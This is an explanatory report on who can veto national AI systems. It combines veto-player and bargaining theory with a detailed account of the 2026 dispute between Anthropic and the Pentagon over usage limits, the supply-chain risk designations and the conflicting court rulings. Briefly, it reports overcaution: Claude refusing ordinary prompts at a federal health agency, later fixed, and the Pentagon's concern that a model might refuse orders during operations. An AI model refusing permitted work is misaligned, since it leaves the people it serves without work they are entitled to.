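# Veto power and dispute resolution in the design and deployment of national AI systems

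## What a veto over an AI system is, and who can hold one

A national AI system is one that a state builds, funds, buys, adapts or must approve for use in its administration or by its population. A party has a veto over such a system if it can stop the system, or a decision about it, without the other parties' agreement. Governments and the companies that train the models can hold a veto. The people a system makes decisions about have one only where a law or an agreement gives them one.

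In a hypothetical case, an immigration ministry buys a language model for its caseworkers and wants it to answer when they ask whether an asylum applicant's story is credible. The developer has trained the model to refuse such questions. Nobody has asked the applicants what they want. The ministry might turn to another supplier, the developer might cut off the ministry's account, and an applicant might find a lawyer. Any of these moves is a veto only if the other parties cannot get around it.

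The developer is the organisation that trains a model and sets its built-in behaviour. The affected community is the people a system makes decisions about, or whose data, language or way of life it uses, whether or not they use the system themselves. The third party is the government, which is usually also the deployer, meaning the organisation that puts the system to use. The different parts of a government seldom all agree. Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, point out that India's central government owns the country's AI infrastructure and policy, while questions of language and cultural acceptability often belong to the states.

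National AI systems come in four kinds. A state may build a model or pay for one, as Saudi Arabia does through HUMAIN, a state-backed company that develops Arabic language models. It may buy or adapt a model from elsewhere, as in the United Arab Emirates, which has partnered with Microsoft and the local firm Core42, aiming to run a fully "AI-native" government by 2027. It may require its own approval before the public can use a model, as China does with chatbots. Public bodies also use automated systems to make decisions about people, such as who must repay a benefit. These kinds overlap. India's programme, with a budget that Singh and Sengupta put at about US$1.14 billion, combines public computing infrastructure with models from private firms. The kind of system still affects a government's position at the start of a dispute, because a state that funds a model can set conditions before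 training, while a state that buys one gets a model whose behaviour someone else has already fixed.

### The stages at which behaviour is set

A system's behaviour results from decisions at eight stages, and different parties can act at each one. In the table, "weights" are the numbers inside a model that training sets. Anyone who has a copy of them can run the model.

| Stage | What it settles | Who can act |
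|---|---|---|
| Training data | The languages, facts and viewpoints from which the model learns | The developer selects; a state can fund, open or restrict collections; communities can withhold material where they control it |
| Behaviour document | How the model should behave, in writing; OpenAI calls its version a Model Spec | The developer writes it; a state can write or amend it if it funds the model or bargains for changes |
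| Post-training | Manner, values and refusals | The developer, or anyone else who has the weights and the skill to train further |
| Release | Whether, when and to whom the model becomes available | The developer; a state whose law requires testing or permission |
| Contract | Permitted uses, price, grounds for ending the service | Developer and deployer, each of whom can decline to sign |
| Daily use | Tasks, instructions, and the weight that staff give to the output | The deployer; the developer too, if it runs the servers |
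| Updates | Whether the behaviour changes after adoption | Whoever runs the servers; a deployer that can keep the old version |
| Withdrawal | Whether the system stops | Developer, deployer, regulator or court |

Early control over a model does not last by itself. Singh and Sengupta describe how a country can gradually lose control of a model through updates, further training on users' feedback and connections to outside services. They find India weak in this area because it lacks a coordinated way of governing models after deployment. A ministry that approved one version of a model has not approved the next, and the approved version may soon be replaced unless the ministry can keep it in place through its contract or by running it on its own servers.

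Writers disagree about who should have the final say over an AI system's release and daily use. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (Wang, 2026) describes two positions. One gives privileged authority to the developers of the most capable models, because they see dangers earliest. The other gives it to the organisation that authorises a particular action and answers for the result. Wang accepts strong developer control over the release of dangerous capabilities but prefers to let the deployer decide on concrete actions, because a developer does not know the local law, contractual duties or chain of approval that bear on a single decision. Wang reads the European Union's AI Act as dividing responsibility between the two. Developers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them, while Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise that oversight and gives them duties such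 as monitoring and keeping logs.

Wang is affiliated with a company and is defending a control scheme of Wang's own design, so the preference for deployers deserves somewhat less weight. The argument also has a gap when the deployer is a state. Wang wants authority to follow consequences, but counts only the legal, operational and commercial consequences for the organisation. In a benefits system, a wrong decision harms the claimant most, so the same principle would give claimants some of the authority.

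### Six sources of veto

A veto can rest on law, a court order, a contract, technical control, a refusal to buy or sell, or a requirement of consent. Law is the most familiar source, as when a statute lets a regulator forbid a system or withhold the approval needed to offer it. A court order is a separate source because it can stop a system that no regulator has forbidden, but judges act only when someone entitled to sue brings a case. The court then holds the veto, and the claimant can only ask the court to use it.

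Contracts can give a veto to either side. A developer's usage policy prohibits some uses of its model, and a customer who ignores it risks losing the service. The customer may also have a right to terminate the contract. Technical control works faster than law or contract, because whoever runs the servers can block an account or switch off the model before a legal dispute is settled. A developer gives up most of that control when it publishes the model's weights. Either side can also refuse to buy or sell without any special right, unless a law compels the deal. A refusal always stops that transaction, but it stops the project only if no other buyer or supplier is suitable.

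The sixth source is required consent, a rule that a measure can go ahead only if the people it affects agree. One example is free, prior and informed consent, the standard under which states and companies ask Indigenous peoples to agree before taking a measure that affects them. It amounts to a veto if a refusal stops the measure, but is weaker if the state may proceed after asking.

A party can formally hold one of these vetoes but be unable to use it. Tran (2026), in *Who Can Change Course?*, a review of writing on AI sovereignty, asks who can revise a decision to deploy a system after a state has committed itself. Suppliers can constrain a government through contracts and technical design even where nobody disputes its jurisdiction. To leave a cloud provider, a public service may have to rewrite its applications, move large datasets, replace its identity and monitoring services and retrain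 its staff. Tran describes two hypothetical hospitals. In one, an oversight committee can order the suspension of a system, but the hospital has no safe way of working without it. In the other, changing supplier would be technically easy, but no responsible body has to consider a well-founded complaint. Tran therefore treats a termination clause as weaker evidence that a public body is free to leave than a migration it has tested. The review gives no figures on how often real public bodies are in either position.

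### Veto, say and appeal

Much of what officials offer affected communities is a say, a right to be heard before a decision without any power over the result. Surveys, public hearings and advisory boards all give people a say. An appeal comes after the decision and can force a review, but the reviewer decides whether anything changes. Neither a say nor an appeal is a veto, though both affect contestability, the degree to which outsiders can challenge a decision and have it changed.

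The best-known attempt to distinguish being heard from having power comes from American city planning. *Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) draws on Arnstein's experience as an adviser to Model Cities, a federal programme for poor neighbourhoods, and ranks participation on eight rungs. The bottom two are manipulation and therapy, in which officials set out to "educate" or "cure" the participants. On the next three, informing, consultation and placation, people receive information, give opinions or sit on committees, but officials keep the right to decide. Arnstein called these three rungs tokenism. Participants begin to gain power at partnership, where the two sides negotiate under rules that neither can change alone. They have more at the next rung, delegated power, and the most at the top, citizen control.

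Her cases show that attending meetings is little evidence of influence. In Providence, elected residents, most of whom went to three to five meetings a week, noticed that the city planned four playgrounds for the white part of a neighbourhood and two for the black part. An official replied with a long technical explanation that most of them could not follow, and they endorsed the plan. In Philadelphia, residents threatened to protest against the city's grant application and won five of eleven seats on the policy committee, money for their own staff, and a veto, which meant that the city's agency could not send a plan to the council until it had settled any differences with them. Federal law still reserved the final veto for the city council, as it did in New Haven, where residents held eleven of twenty-one seats on the board. A community can therefore have a majority on the body that draws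 up a plan, and the council can still veto the plan.

People can influence a decision without holding a veto. Planners in Denver believed that residents who bought from overpriced local shops needed consumer education. The residents explained that the shops also gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, and the two sides agreed to set up credit institutions instead. Nobody had a veto over that decision, but the planners listened. Arnstein objected that nothing obliged them to. She also warned that her ladder simplifies, since neither the powerful nor the powerless form a single bloc and real programmes might need 150 rungs. Tran similarly argues that an AI advisory panel may improve awareness, but gives nobody a way to get problems corrected if its findings never reach the people who control the contract or the deployment.

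### Tsebelis's account of veto players

The ladder measures a community's power against that of officials, but it does not address what happens when several parties can each block a decision. The political scientist George Tsebelis developed a theory of this for legislatures and governments, in which a veto player is any person or body that must agree before the status quo can change. *Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis, 1995) argues that change becomes harder as veto players become more numerous, as their positions move apart, and as each becomes more united internally. Tsebelis calls the set of alternatives that could replace the status quo its winset, and if the winset is empty, the status quo remains.

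The theory also applies to disputes about AI systems. Suppose a developer, a government and an affected community each hold a veto over how strictly a national chatbot refuses questions on politics. Strictness runs from 0 (it refuses none) to 10 (it refuses all of them). The developer's ideal is 3, the government's 7 and the community's 4. Unlike in the asylum case, the government wants more refusals than the developer does. Each party prefers levels closer to its ideal, so a party with ideal *i* accepts a move from the status quo *q* to a new point *x* when |*x* − *i*| < |*q* − *i*|.

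| Status quo | Developer (ideal 3) accepts | Government (ideal 7) accepts | Community (ideal 4) accepts | All three accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | between 1 and 5 | between 5 and 9 | between 3 and 5 | nothing |
| 9 | anything below 9 | between 5 and 9 | anything below 9 | between 5 and 9 |

If the chatbot starts at 5, no change suits all three, because the developer accepts only a laxer chatbot and the government only a stricter one. If it starts at 9, all three want fewer refusals and would prefer any point between 5 and 9. Without the government's veto, a chatbot at 9 could move to any lower point on the scale, because the developer and the community would each prefer even a chatbot that refuses nothing.

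The community's veto makes no difference in either row. Its ideal lies between the other two, so it prefers any change that both the developer and the government prefer to the status quo. Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, calls such a player "absorbed". A formal veto meant to protect a community may therefore add nothing to the constraints already in place. Whether it does depends on the players' positions. If the community's ideal and the status quo were both at 9, the community alone would block every change. The community's veto would also matter if the government had none. From a status quo of 5, the developer on its own could go down almost to 1, but the community would refuse anything at or below 3.

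The outcome also depends on who makes the proposal. Suppose the status quo is 9 and one party can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The government would propose 7, its ideal, and the others would accept. The developer would propose a point just above 5, the laxest setting that the government still prefers to 9. All three vetoes are the same in both cases, but the outcome differs by almost two points.

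A veto in this sense preserves the status quo. Before an AI system enters service, a veto keeps it out, and once the system is running, a veto over changes can keep it running. The power to switch the system off without anyone else's agreement goes beyond a veto, because a veto player's consent is necessary for a change but not sufficient. Tsebelis takes no side between stability and change, remarking that people favour stability when they like the status quo.

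Ganghof (2003) argues in *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis* that a scholar who is free to choose which actors count as veto players, and what each of them wants, can explain almost any outcome. He cites a study of British pension reform in which a supposedly powerful government made concessions, and the author preserved the explanation by dividing the executive into separate players. The numbers 3, 7 and 4 can be misused in the same way. If an analyst places a government at 7 only because it blocked a move to 4, the model does not explain why the government blocked it. The analyst needs separate evidence of what the government wanted.

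### Threats, side payments and the cost of waiting

Ganghof notes that Tsebelis's model does not allow for side payments. A government at 7 might get a developer at 3 to accept a stricter chatbot by paying more or by conceding on where the data are stored. When parties care about different things, many veto players can agree on a change that each would reject on its own.

Trades of this kind help to explain why governments in the European Union seldom block legislation when they have the power to. The adoption rate of European Commission proposals stayed above 90 per cent for decades, even as new member states joined. König and Junge (2009), in *Why Don't Veto Players Use Their Power?*, compared governments' positions on 48 proposals with their votes. Models that treated each proposal separately could hardly account for the agreement. Governments agreed partly because the Commission tended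 to propose changes where they wanted to move policy in the same direction. Where they still disagreed about how far to go, the study found that they could all gain by trading support across proposals in the same policy field or under negotiation at the same time. This is evidence that such bargains were available, and somewhat weaker evidence that governments made them. In either case, the power to veto may have influenced what was proposed, even when no government used it.

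The model also leaves out threats. It assumes that the status quo continues if the parties fail to agree. *Bargaining in the Shadow of Power* (Powell, 1996) studies negotiations in which either side can instead impose a settlement by legal, military or political means, and only that side knows how much it would lose by doing so. A government that can exclude a developer from public contracts, the kind of pressure at issue between the Pentagon and Anthropic, may win a concession that the developer would otherwise have vetoed.

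Patience also affects the terms each side gets. In *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, Muthoo (2000) gives the example of a house whose owner would sell for £50,000 and whose buyer would pay up to £70,000. If both are equally impatient, they will probably settle at £60,000, but if the buyer is desperate and the owner is in no hurry, the price may be £69,000. Each side's alternatives matter as well. The owner may have another offer, and she can live in the house until she sells it. A ministry with a second supplier or a serviceable older system is in a similar position. Muthoo argues that public promises can also strengthen a negotiator by making it harder to back down, although two sides that have made incompatible promises may reach deadlock.

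All of these burdens fall unevenly. A large developer can wait for other customers and a ministry can carry on with its old procedures, but a claimant whose payments have stopped loses money every week the dispute goes on.

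## Anthropic and the Pentagon: a developer's limits on military use

In February 2026 the US Department of Defense gave Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, three days to drop two limits on how the military could use them. Anthropic refused, and the government declared it a supply-chain risk under two statutes. Anthropic challenged both designations. A federal court in California ruled for the company in August, and an appeals court in Washington ruled against it in September, on largely the same facts. The Trump administration and the courts call the department the Department of War.

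### The two limits and the failed talks

US intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that Anthropic obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after eighteen months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for military customers was looser than its commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision.

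These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic supplied the model, and the Pentagon or its contractors ran it. Once the model was deployed, the company could not read the prompts, alter the model or shut it down, so it had no technical means of enforcing its policy. It did control the model's training, and through training the model's refusals, which became important in the Washington case.

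In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform for AI tools. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and let the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" term.

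Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the talks, exchanged emails and draft contract language from December to early March. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. On surveillance, he argued that AI can do things that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers if it wanted to.

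The two sides also remember a meeting on 4 December differently. Michael later declared that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. He took this as claiming the right to approve military operations. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy, and described the remark as an offer to permit exceptions. Even on the court's reading, a commander who needed an exception during an operation would have had to ask Anthropic for it.

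Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. By Anthropic's undisputed account, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but added that he had many other vendors who would never hold a veto over the department. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the designation implies that Anthropic endangers national security, while invoking the Act implies that national security depends on its services. On 26 February Amodei said publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

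### The announcements of 27 February and the determinations of 3 March

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order on social media for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but he gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth directed his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk. He also announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic, even business unconnected with defence. He accused the company of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

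Civilian agencies acted within hours. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, suspended Anthropic's models on its AI platform, the federal personnel office blocked access to Claude, and the State Department told staff to cancel everything with the company. The following week, the Treasury said it was ending its use, and the National Nuclear Security Administration issued stop-work orders. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it. The company estimated that the full measures would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence-related clients and cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

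The formal paperwork came after the announcements. Michael signed a four-page risk memorandum on Monday 2 March, one business day after Hegseth's post, and Hegseth made determinations under both statutes on 3 March. Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, writing that "we are very close here".

### The argument for each side

The government's best argument concerns democratic responsibility. Elected leaders and their appointees answer for military decisions, and Congress and the courts set limits on them, while a company answers to its owners and customers. If each supplier could add its own prohibitions to the law, the military would have to know the policies of every company whose software it uses and follow them during a war. The America First Policy Institute was the only outside group to file a brief for the government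 in the Washington case. Its statement, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a vendor can create an operational risk simply by being able to withhold, alter or put conditions on a critical technology, even if it has no intent to sabotage.

Anthropic's best argument is that a supplier may decline to sell a product for a use it considers unsafe, and a customer who dislikes the terms can go elsewhere. Its lawyer told the appeals court that the government could choose not to buy the model if it did not meet the government's needs (Bloomberg, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026). On autonomous weapons, the company also had knowledge the Pentagon lacked, because it had trained and tested the models and knew many of the ways they failed.

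Anthropic's two limits are not equally well justified. Its objection to autonomous weapons was mostly that the models were not reliable enough. Tests could in principle settle that claim, and better models might remove the objection. Its objection to surveillance was partly that American law is out of date. Many people may agree, but that is a judgement about what the law ought to be. The government's argument about elected institutions is strongest on that kind of question, though it does not show that a company must sell.

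Whether Anthropic held a veto depends on how easily the Pentagon could replace it. Hegseth said that he had many other vendors. If so, Anthropic could withhold Claude but could not block any military activity. The six-month phase-out, however, suggests that Claude was already hard to remove. Neither point shows that the Pentagon needed to keep other companies from dealing with Anthropic.

The Americans whom the military might have surveilled took no part in the negotiations. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology later filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the appeals court, which represented those Americans' interests but gave them no power over the terms.

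### Two statutes on supply-chain risk

The Pentagon relied on two laws that allow the government to exclude a supplier from sensitive information technology without the usual procedure for barring a contractor. The first, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, applies only to the military. Congress enacted it in a defence law for 2011, out of concern that a globalised technology industry left military networks open to attack. Executive agencies in general can use the second, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, which is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA).

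Sections 3252 and 4713 differ mainly in whose conduct counts as a risk. Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function into it or otherwise subvert it. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that Section 4713 refers to "any person" and ends its list of acts with extracting data and the phrase "otherwise manipulate".

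| Question | § 3252, California court | § 4713, Washington appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk? | An adversary | Any person |
| Does the statute require a hostile motive? | Yes | No, by two votes to one |
| Did Anthropic fit the definition? | No | Yes |
| Did the Pentagon properly rule out milder measures? | No | Yes |
| Was the procedure adequate? | No, it required notice beforehand | Yes, and any lapse under the statute was harmless |
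| Did the government retaliate for speech? | Yes | No |

Under § 3252 the secretary must consult procurement officials, find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and explain to congressional committees which measures he considered. The statute gives him no power over other agencies' purchases, or to forbid defence contractors from dealing with a company on anything outside the covered systems.

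### The California rulings

Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, in California, issued a preliminary injunction that suspended the president's order, Hegseth's order and the § 3252 designation. The injunction left the Pentagon free to stop buying from Anthropic by ordinary lawful means. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay. The two sides later agreed to pause that appeal until the Washington court had ruled.

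On 27 August Lin made the result final in a 59-page decision. The California court first considered whether the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. Under the usual test, a plaintiff must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech. Lin relied on officials' statements to find that motive. Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael had written that the company's risk level rose partly because it behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

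The government answered that it would have reached the same assessment if Anthropic had refused the contract term silently. Lin rejected this for two reasons. First, the limits had been in force for two years, during which the Pentagon gave the company high security clearances and never recorded a supply-chain concern. Second, the government also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract said. Lin took this as an admission that the company would have faced the measures even if it had accepted the Pentagon's terms on 27 February.

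There is evidence against her reading too. Hegseth made his threat on 24 February, two days before Amodei's public refusal, and explicitly tied it to the contract term. Trump complained in his post that Anthropic wanted the military to obey its terms of service. If Anthropic had signed, the announcements probably would not have followed that afternoon, whatever Amodei had said in the press. Lin's finding is more convincing as an explanation of how broad the response was. A dispute over contract terms does not explain why the nuclear regulator had to turn down Claude, or why a company that sells to the military could not buy Anthropic's products for unrelated work.

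Lin then considered whether Anthropic met the definition of a risk. In her view, § 3252 is directed at covert acts, such as hidden malicious code, and a company that openly insists on contract terms is doing the opposite. Michael had warned in his memorandum that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour mid-operation. The company's technical evidence contradicted him. A deployed Claude model does not change, Anthropic cannot access it, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before it replaces the old one. The government did not dispute this evidence and argued instead that Anthropic might hide something in a future version. But it conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model, meaning one whose inner workings nobody can fully inspect.

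The Pentagon had also broken the statute's procedural rules. Hegseth wrote that less intrusive measures were not available, but neither the memorandum nor his letters to Congress discussed any. Lin found that the speed of the paperwork and Michael's friendly email of 4 March were signs that the official reason was a pretext. She also pointed to the government's continuing interest in Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. In April White House officials discussed working with the company on it, and news outlets reported that the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use it.

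Lin held that due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure, required the government to warn Anthropic and let it reply before acting. She relied on the Washington appeals court's own rulings, including one issued nine days earlier about Hesai, which the Pentagon had labelled a "Chinese military company". With advance notice, Anthropic could have explained at once that it had no remote access to Claude Gov.

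Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she ruled for several agencies on one claim because they had taken only interim steps or none. The government admitted that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with the company, but it had never withdrawn the ban. Lin refused to delay her injunction even by seven days.

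### The Washington rulings

The challenge to the § 4713 designation went straight to the Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit, which has jurisdiction over petitions under that law. On 8 April three judges, Karen Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, declined to suspend the designation while they considered the case. They called the questions "novel and difficult" but thought the balance of harms favoured the government, according to reasoning reproduced on a legal blog, The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed a financial risk to one company against judicial management of how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. So from April the § 4713 designation was in force while the other was suspended, and contractors still could not safely use Claude on Pentagon work.

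The judges also asked both sides whether Anthropic could affect how its models worked before or after delivery. The law firm Jones Walker noted that this was the factual point Lin had relied on when she granted the first injunction. The administrative law blog Notice & Comment reported that the judges pressed both sides on the "black box" nature of the models at the hearing on 19 May.

On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one, in an opinion by Katsas. The law firm Steptoe, in *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), explains that the court asked only whether Hegseth's judgement was reasonable and resolved ambiguities in the government's favour because national security was at stake. It found his judgement reasonable because Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic had asserted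 that a possible military operation would breach its terms of use. The Pentagon feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during a battle, and the court accepted this as a supply-chain risk even though nobody at Anthropic meant any harm.

This reasoning moves the risk from after delivery to training. Anthropic's inability to reach a deployed model did not matter, because the company had already shaped the model's behaviour. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic's later petition quotes the majority as reading "otherwise manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control". The law would then apply regardless of the company's motive. Every developer of language models decides through post-training what its models will refuse, so on this reading every developer manipulates its product.

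The evidence of refusals is thin. The California record contains one such incident, in which the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency. Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to fix the problem. Claude Gov, the military's version, had different safeguards. The record attributes the concern about the military operation to an unnamed Anthropic executive who questioned a use of Claude in conversation with a software vendor. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection. A court that asks only whether a decision was reasonable can accept evidence of this kind, but such evidence gives little idea of how often Claude Gov would refuse an order. The rulings and commentaries contain no test results that measure this.

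Henderson dissented. According to Steptoe's summary, she argued that § 4713 requires the same kind of malicious intent as § 3252, so the Pentagon had used § 4713 unlawfully. Her reading has support in the statute's wording. "Otherwise manipulate" ends a list that includes sabotage and the malicious introduction of unwanted functions, and courts often read a general phrase in light of the specific words before it. The majority could answer that Congress attached "maliciously" to one item on the list and not to the last.

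On the constitutional question, the majority held that the Pentagon had notified Anthropic promptly and given it a fair chance to contest the decision. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), reports that the court excused the missing procedure because of urgency, noting that the Iran war had begun within days of the dispute. The court also held that the Pentagon's failure to follow the statute's advance procedures was harmless, since a reply from Anthropic would not have changed Hegseth's mind. That test is discouraging for suppliers, because it lets an official who has already made up his mind skip hearing from them.

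The majority agreed that Anthropic had engaged in protected speech and had suffered harm, but found no causal connection between the two. It concluded that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term that the department considered essential.

### Where the rulings conflict

The courts reached different results on motive because the statutes are worded differently. The appeals court did not dispute Lin's view that § 3252 requires bad intent or that Anthropic had shown none. Both rulings can be right on that point. If so, § 4713 makes § 3252 almost unnecessary, because a secretary who cannot prove hostility can use § 4713.

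The wording does not explain why the courts disagreed about speech. Both looked at the same weeks of negotiation and press coverage, but Lin saw punishment for criticism and the appeals court saw a failed contract. This is partly because they reviewed different measures. Lin reviewed a formal designation as well as the president's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors, both of which were announced in angry public posts. The appeals court reviewed an exclusion from Pentagon supply contracts, which is much more like an ordinary buying decision. Even so, Hegseth made both formal determinations on the same day.

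Neither court decided who should set the limits on military AI. Lin took it as undisputed that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers, and the appeals court held that it may exclude a supplier that rejects its terms. No court ordered Anthropic to provide Claude without limits or the Pentagon to accept those limits. The government did not carry out its threat to use the Defense Production Act, so the courts never had to decide whether it could compel a developer to sell or retrain a model. Both parties remained free to refuse a deal, and the litigation was about how severely the government could penalize Anthropic for refusing.

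Those consequences can still work as a veto over future suppliers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a logistics company would become a supply-chain risk by refusing to send staff into a war zone without protection, or a cloud provider by threatening to cut off service over unpaid bills. The firm advises businesses that depend on government contracts, so it has a reason to stress such dangers. Still, the majority's definition has no obvious limit that would exclude these cases. A smaller developer that had watched Anthropic's year in court might well accept the Pentagon's terms without arguing.

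Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The company argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Leon Panetta, a former director of the CIA, supported Anthropic, as did Catholic scholars and other former national security officials (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

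Full courts rarely grant such requests. But Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted on 20 November that the full D.C. Circuit probably would grant this one, because it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small basis for a forecast, though the dissent and the conflict with California make this petition stronger than most. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November.

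Until it does, both results stand. Lin's permanent injunction still blocks the § 3252 designation and the related orders by other agencies, while the Pentagon may exclude Anthropic from its own contracts under § 4713. The scope of that exclusion is unclear. Steptoe pointed out in October that the Pentagon had still not posted a formal order on the government's contracting website, which it must do to apply the exclusion broadly. Mondaq adds that contractors do not have to remove Anthropic's products until a contracting officer tells them to in writing.

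### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break on 27 February. In an internal memo that the press obtained, Amodei called the deal's "safety layer" "safety theater". He was writing about a competitor on the day his company lost the customer, so his opinion is not independent evidence of what the contract does.

OpenAI set a different kind of limit, according to its published account of the agreement. It accepted use for all lawful purposes but announced prohibitions on mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. The contract language it released applied the weapons limit only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy already requires human control. In early March, after public criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added a sentence against intentional domestic surveillance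 of Americans.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | Permitted uses, with two exclusions | All lawful purposes |
| Autonomous weapons | Excluded, whatever the law allows | Limited where law or policy requires human control |
| Surveillance of Americans | Mass surveillance excluded, whatever the law allows | Intentional domestic surveillance excluded, with reference to existing law |
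| Technical control | None over deployed Claude Gov models | OpenAI runs its own safeguards in the cloud |

Anthropic wanted promises that would survive a change in the law, but it could not enforce them on deployed models. OpenAI accepted the law as the general standard but kept its models in the cloud, where it could run its own filters and involve staff with security clearances. If those filters work as OpenAI describes, OpenAI may have more practical influence over daily use than Anthropic had, even though the Pentagon can change its own policy on human control without asking the company. The agreement also makes the government's treatment of Anthropic harder to explain, because a supplier that can block a request in real time fits Michael's description of an operational risk better than one that cannot reach its model.

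### Federal purchasing rules on neutrality and lawful use

The government also has rules on what a model may say, which are separate from the Pentagon's demand about what a model may do and began before that dispute. President Trump's executive order of 23 July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, allows agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, truth-seeking, calls for accurate answers to factual questions and an admission of uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. The second, ideological neutrality, forbids developers to deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as one such ideology. It also lets the budget office make exceptions for national security systems.

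The Office of Management and Budget turned these principles into instructions in memorandum M-26-04 of 11 December 2025 and gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to change their purchasing procedures. A vendor must supply at least its acceptable use policy, guidance for users, a way for them to report outputs that break the principles, and a summary of the model's training, risks and limitations. Agencies can also ask how the developer trained and adjusted the model, what instructions it runs under and how it performed in bias tests, but they should not normally demand the model's weights.

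Under these rules, a developer can meet much of the neutrality requirement by showing the agency the instructions and specifications behind a model's judgements, so it does not always have to retrain the model. If an agency finds a breach, the vendor gets a reasonable time to correct it. After that, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for the cost of removing the system. The agency can veto the purchase but has no direct power to rewrite the model that the developer sells to everyone else. A developer that relies on federal sales may change that model anyway, because maintaining two versions is expensive.

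The principles are hard to apply where people disagree about what neutrality means. A model that declines to take sides on a contested question may satisfy one official and seem evasive to another. Under the order, the buying agency, and so the current administration, first judges whether a model follows the principles. Requiring vendors to disclose how they shape a model's answers is easier to defend, since officials of any party can use that information.

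GSA proposed extending the lawful-use demand to civilian purchasing. On 6 March 2026, a week after the break with Anthropic, it published a draft contract clause that would license the government to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose". The clause would also bar the system from refusing to produce outputs or analyses because of the vendor's discretionary policies, and would require compliance with the two neutrality principles. GSA took comments until 3 April. The clause does not bind vendors until GSA puts it into contracts.

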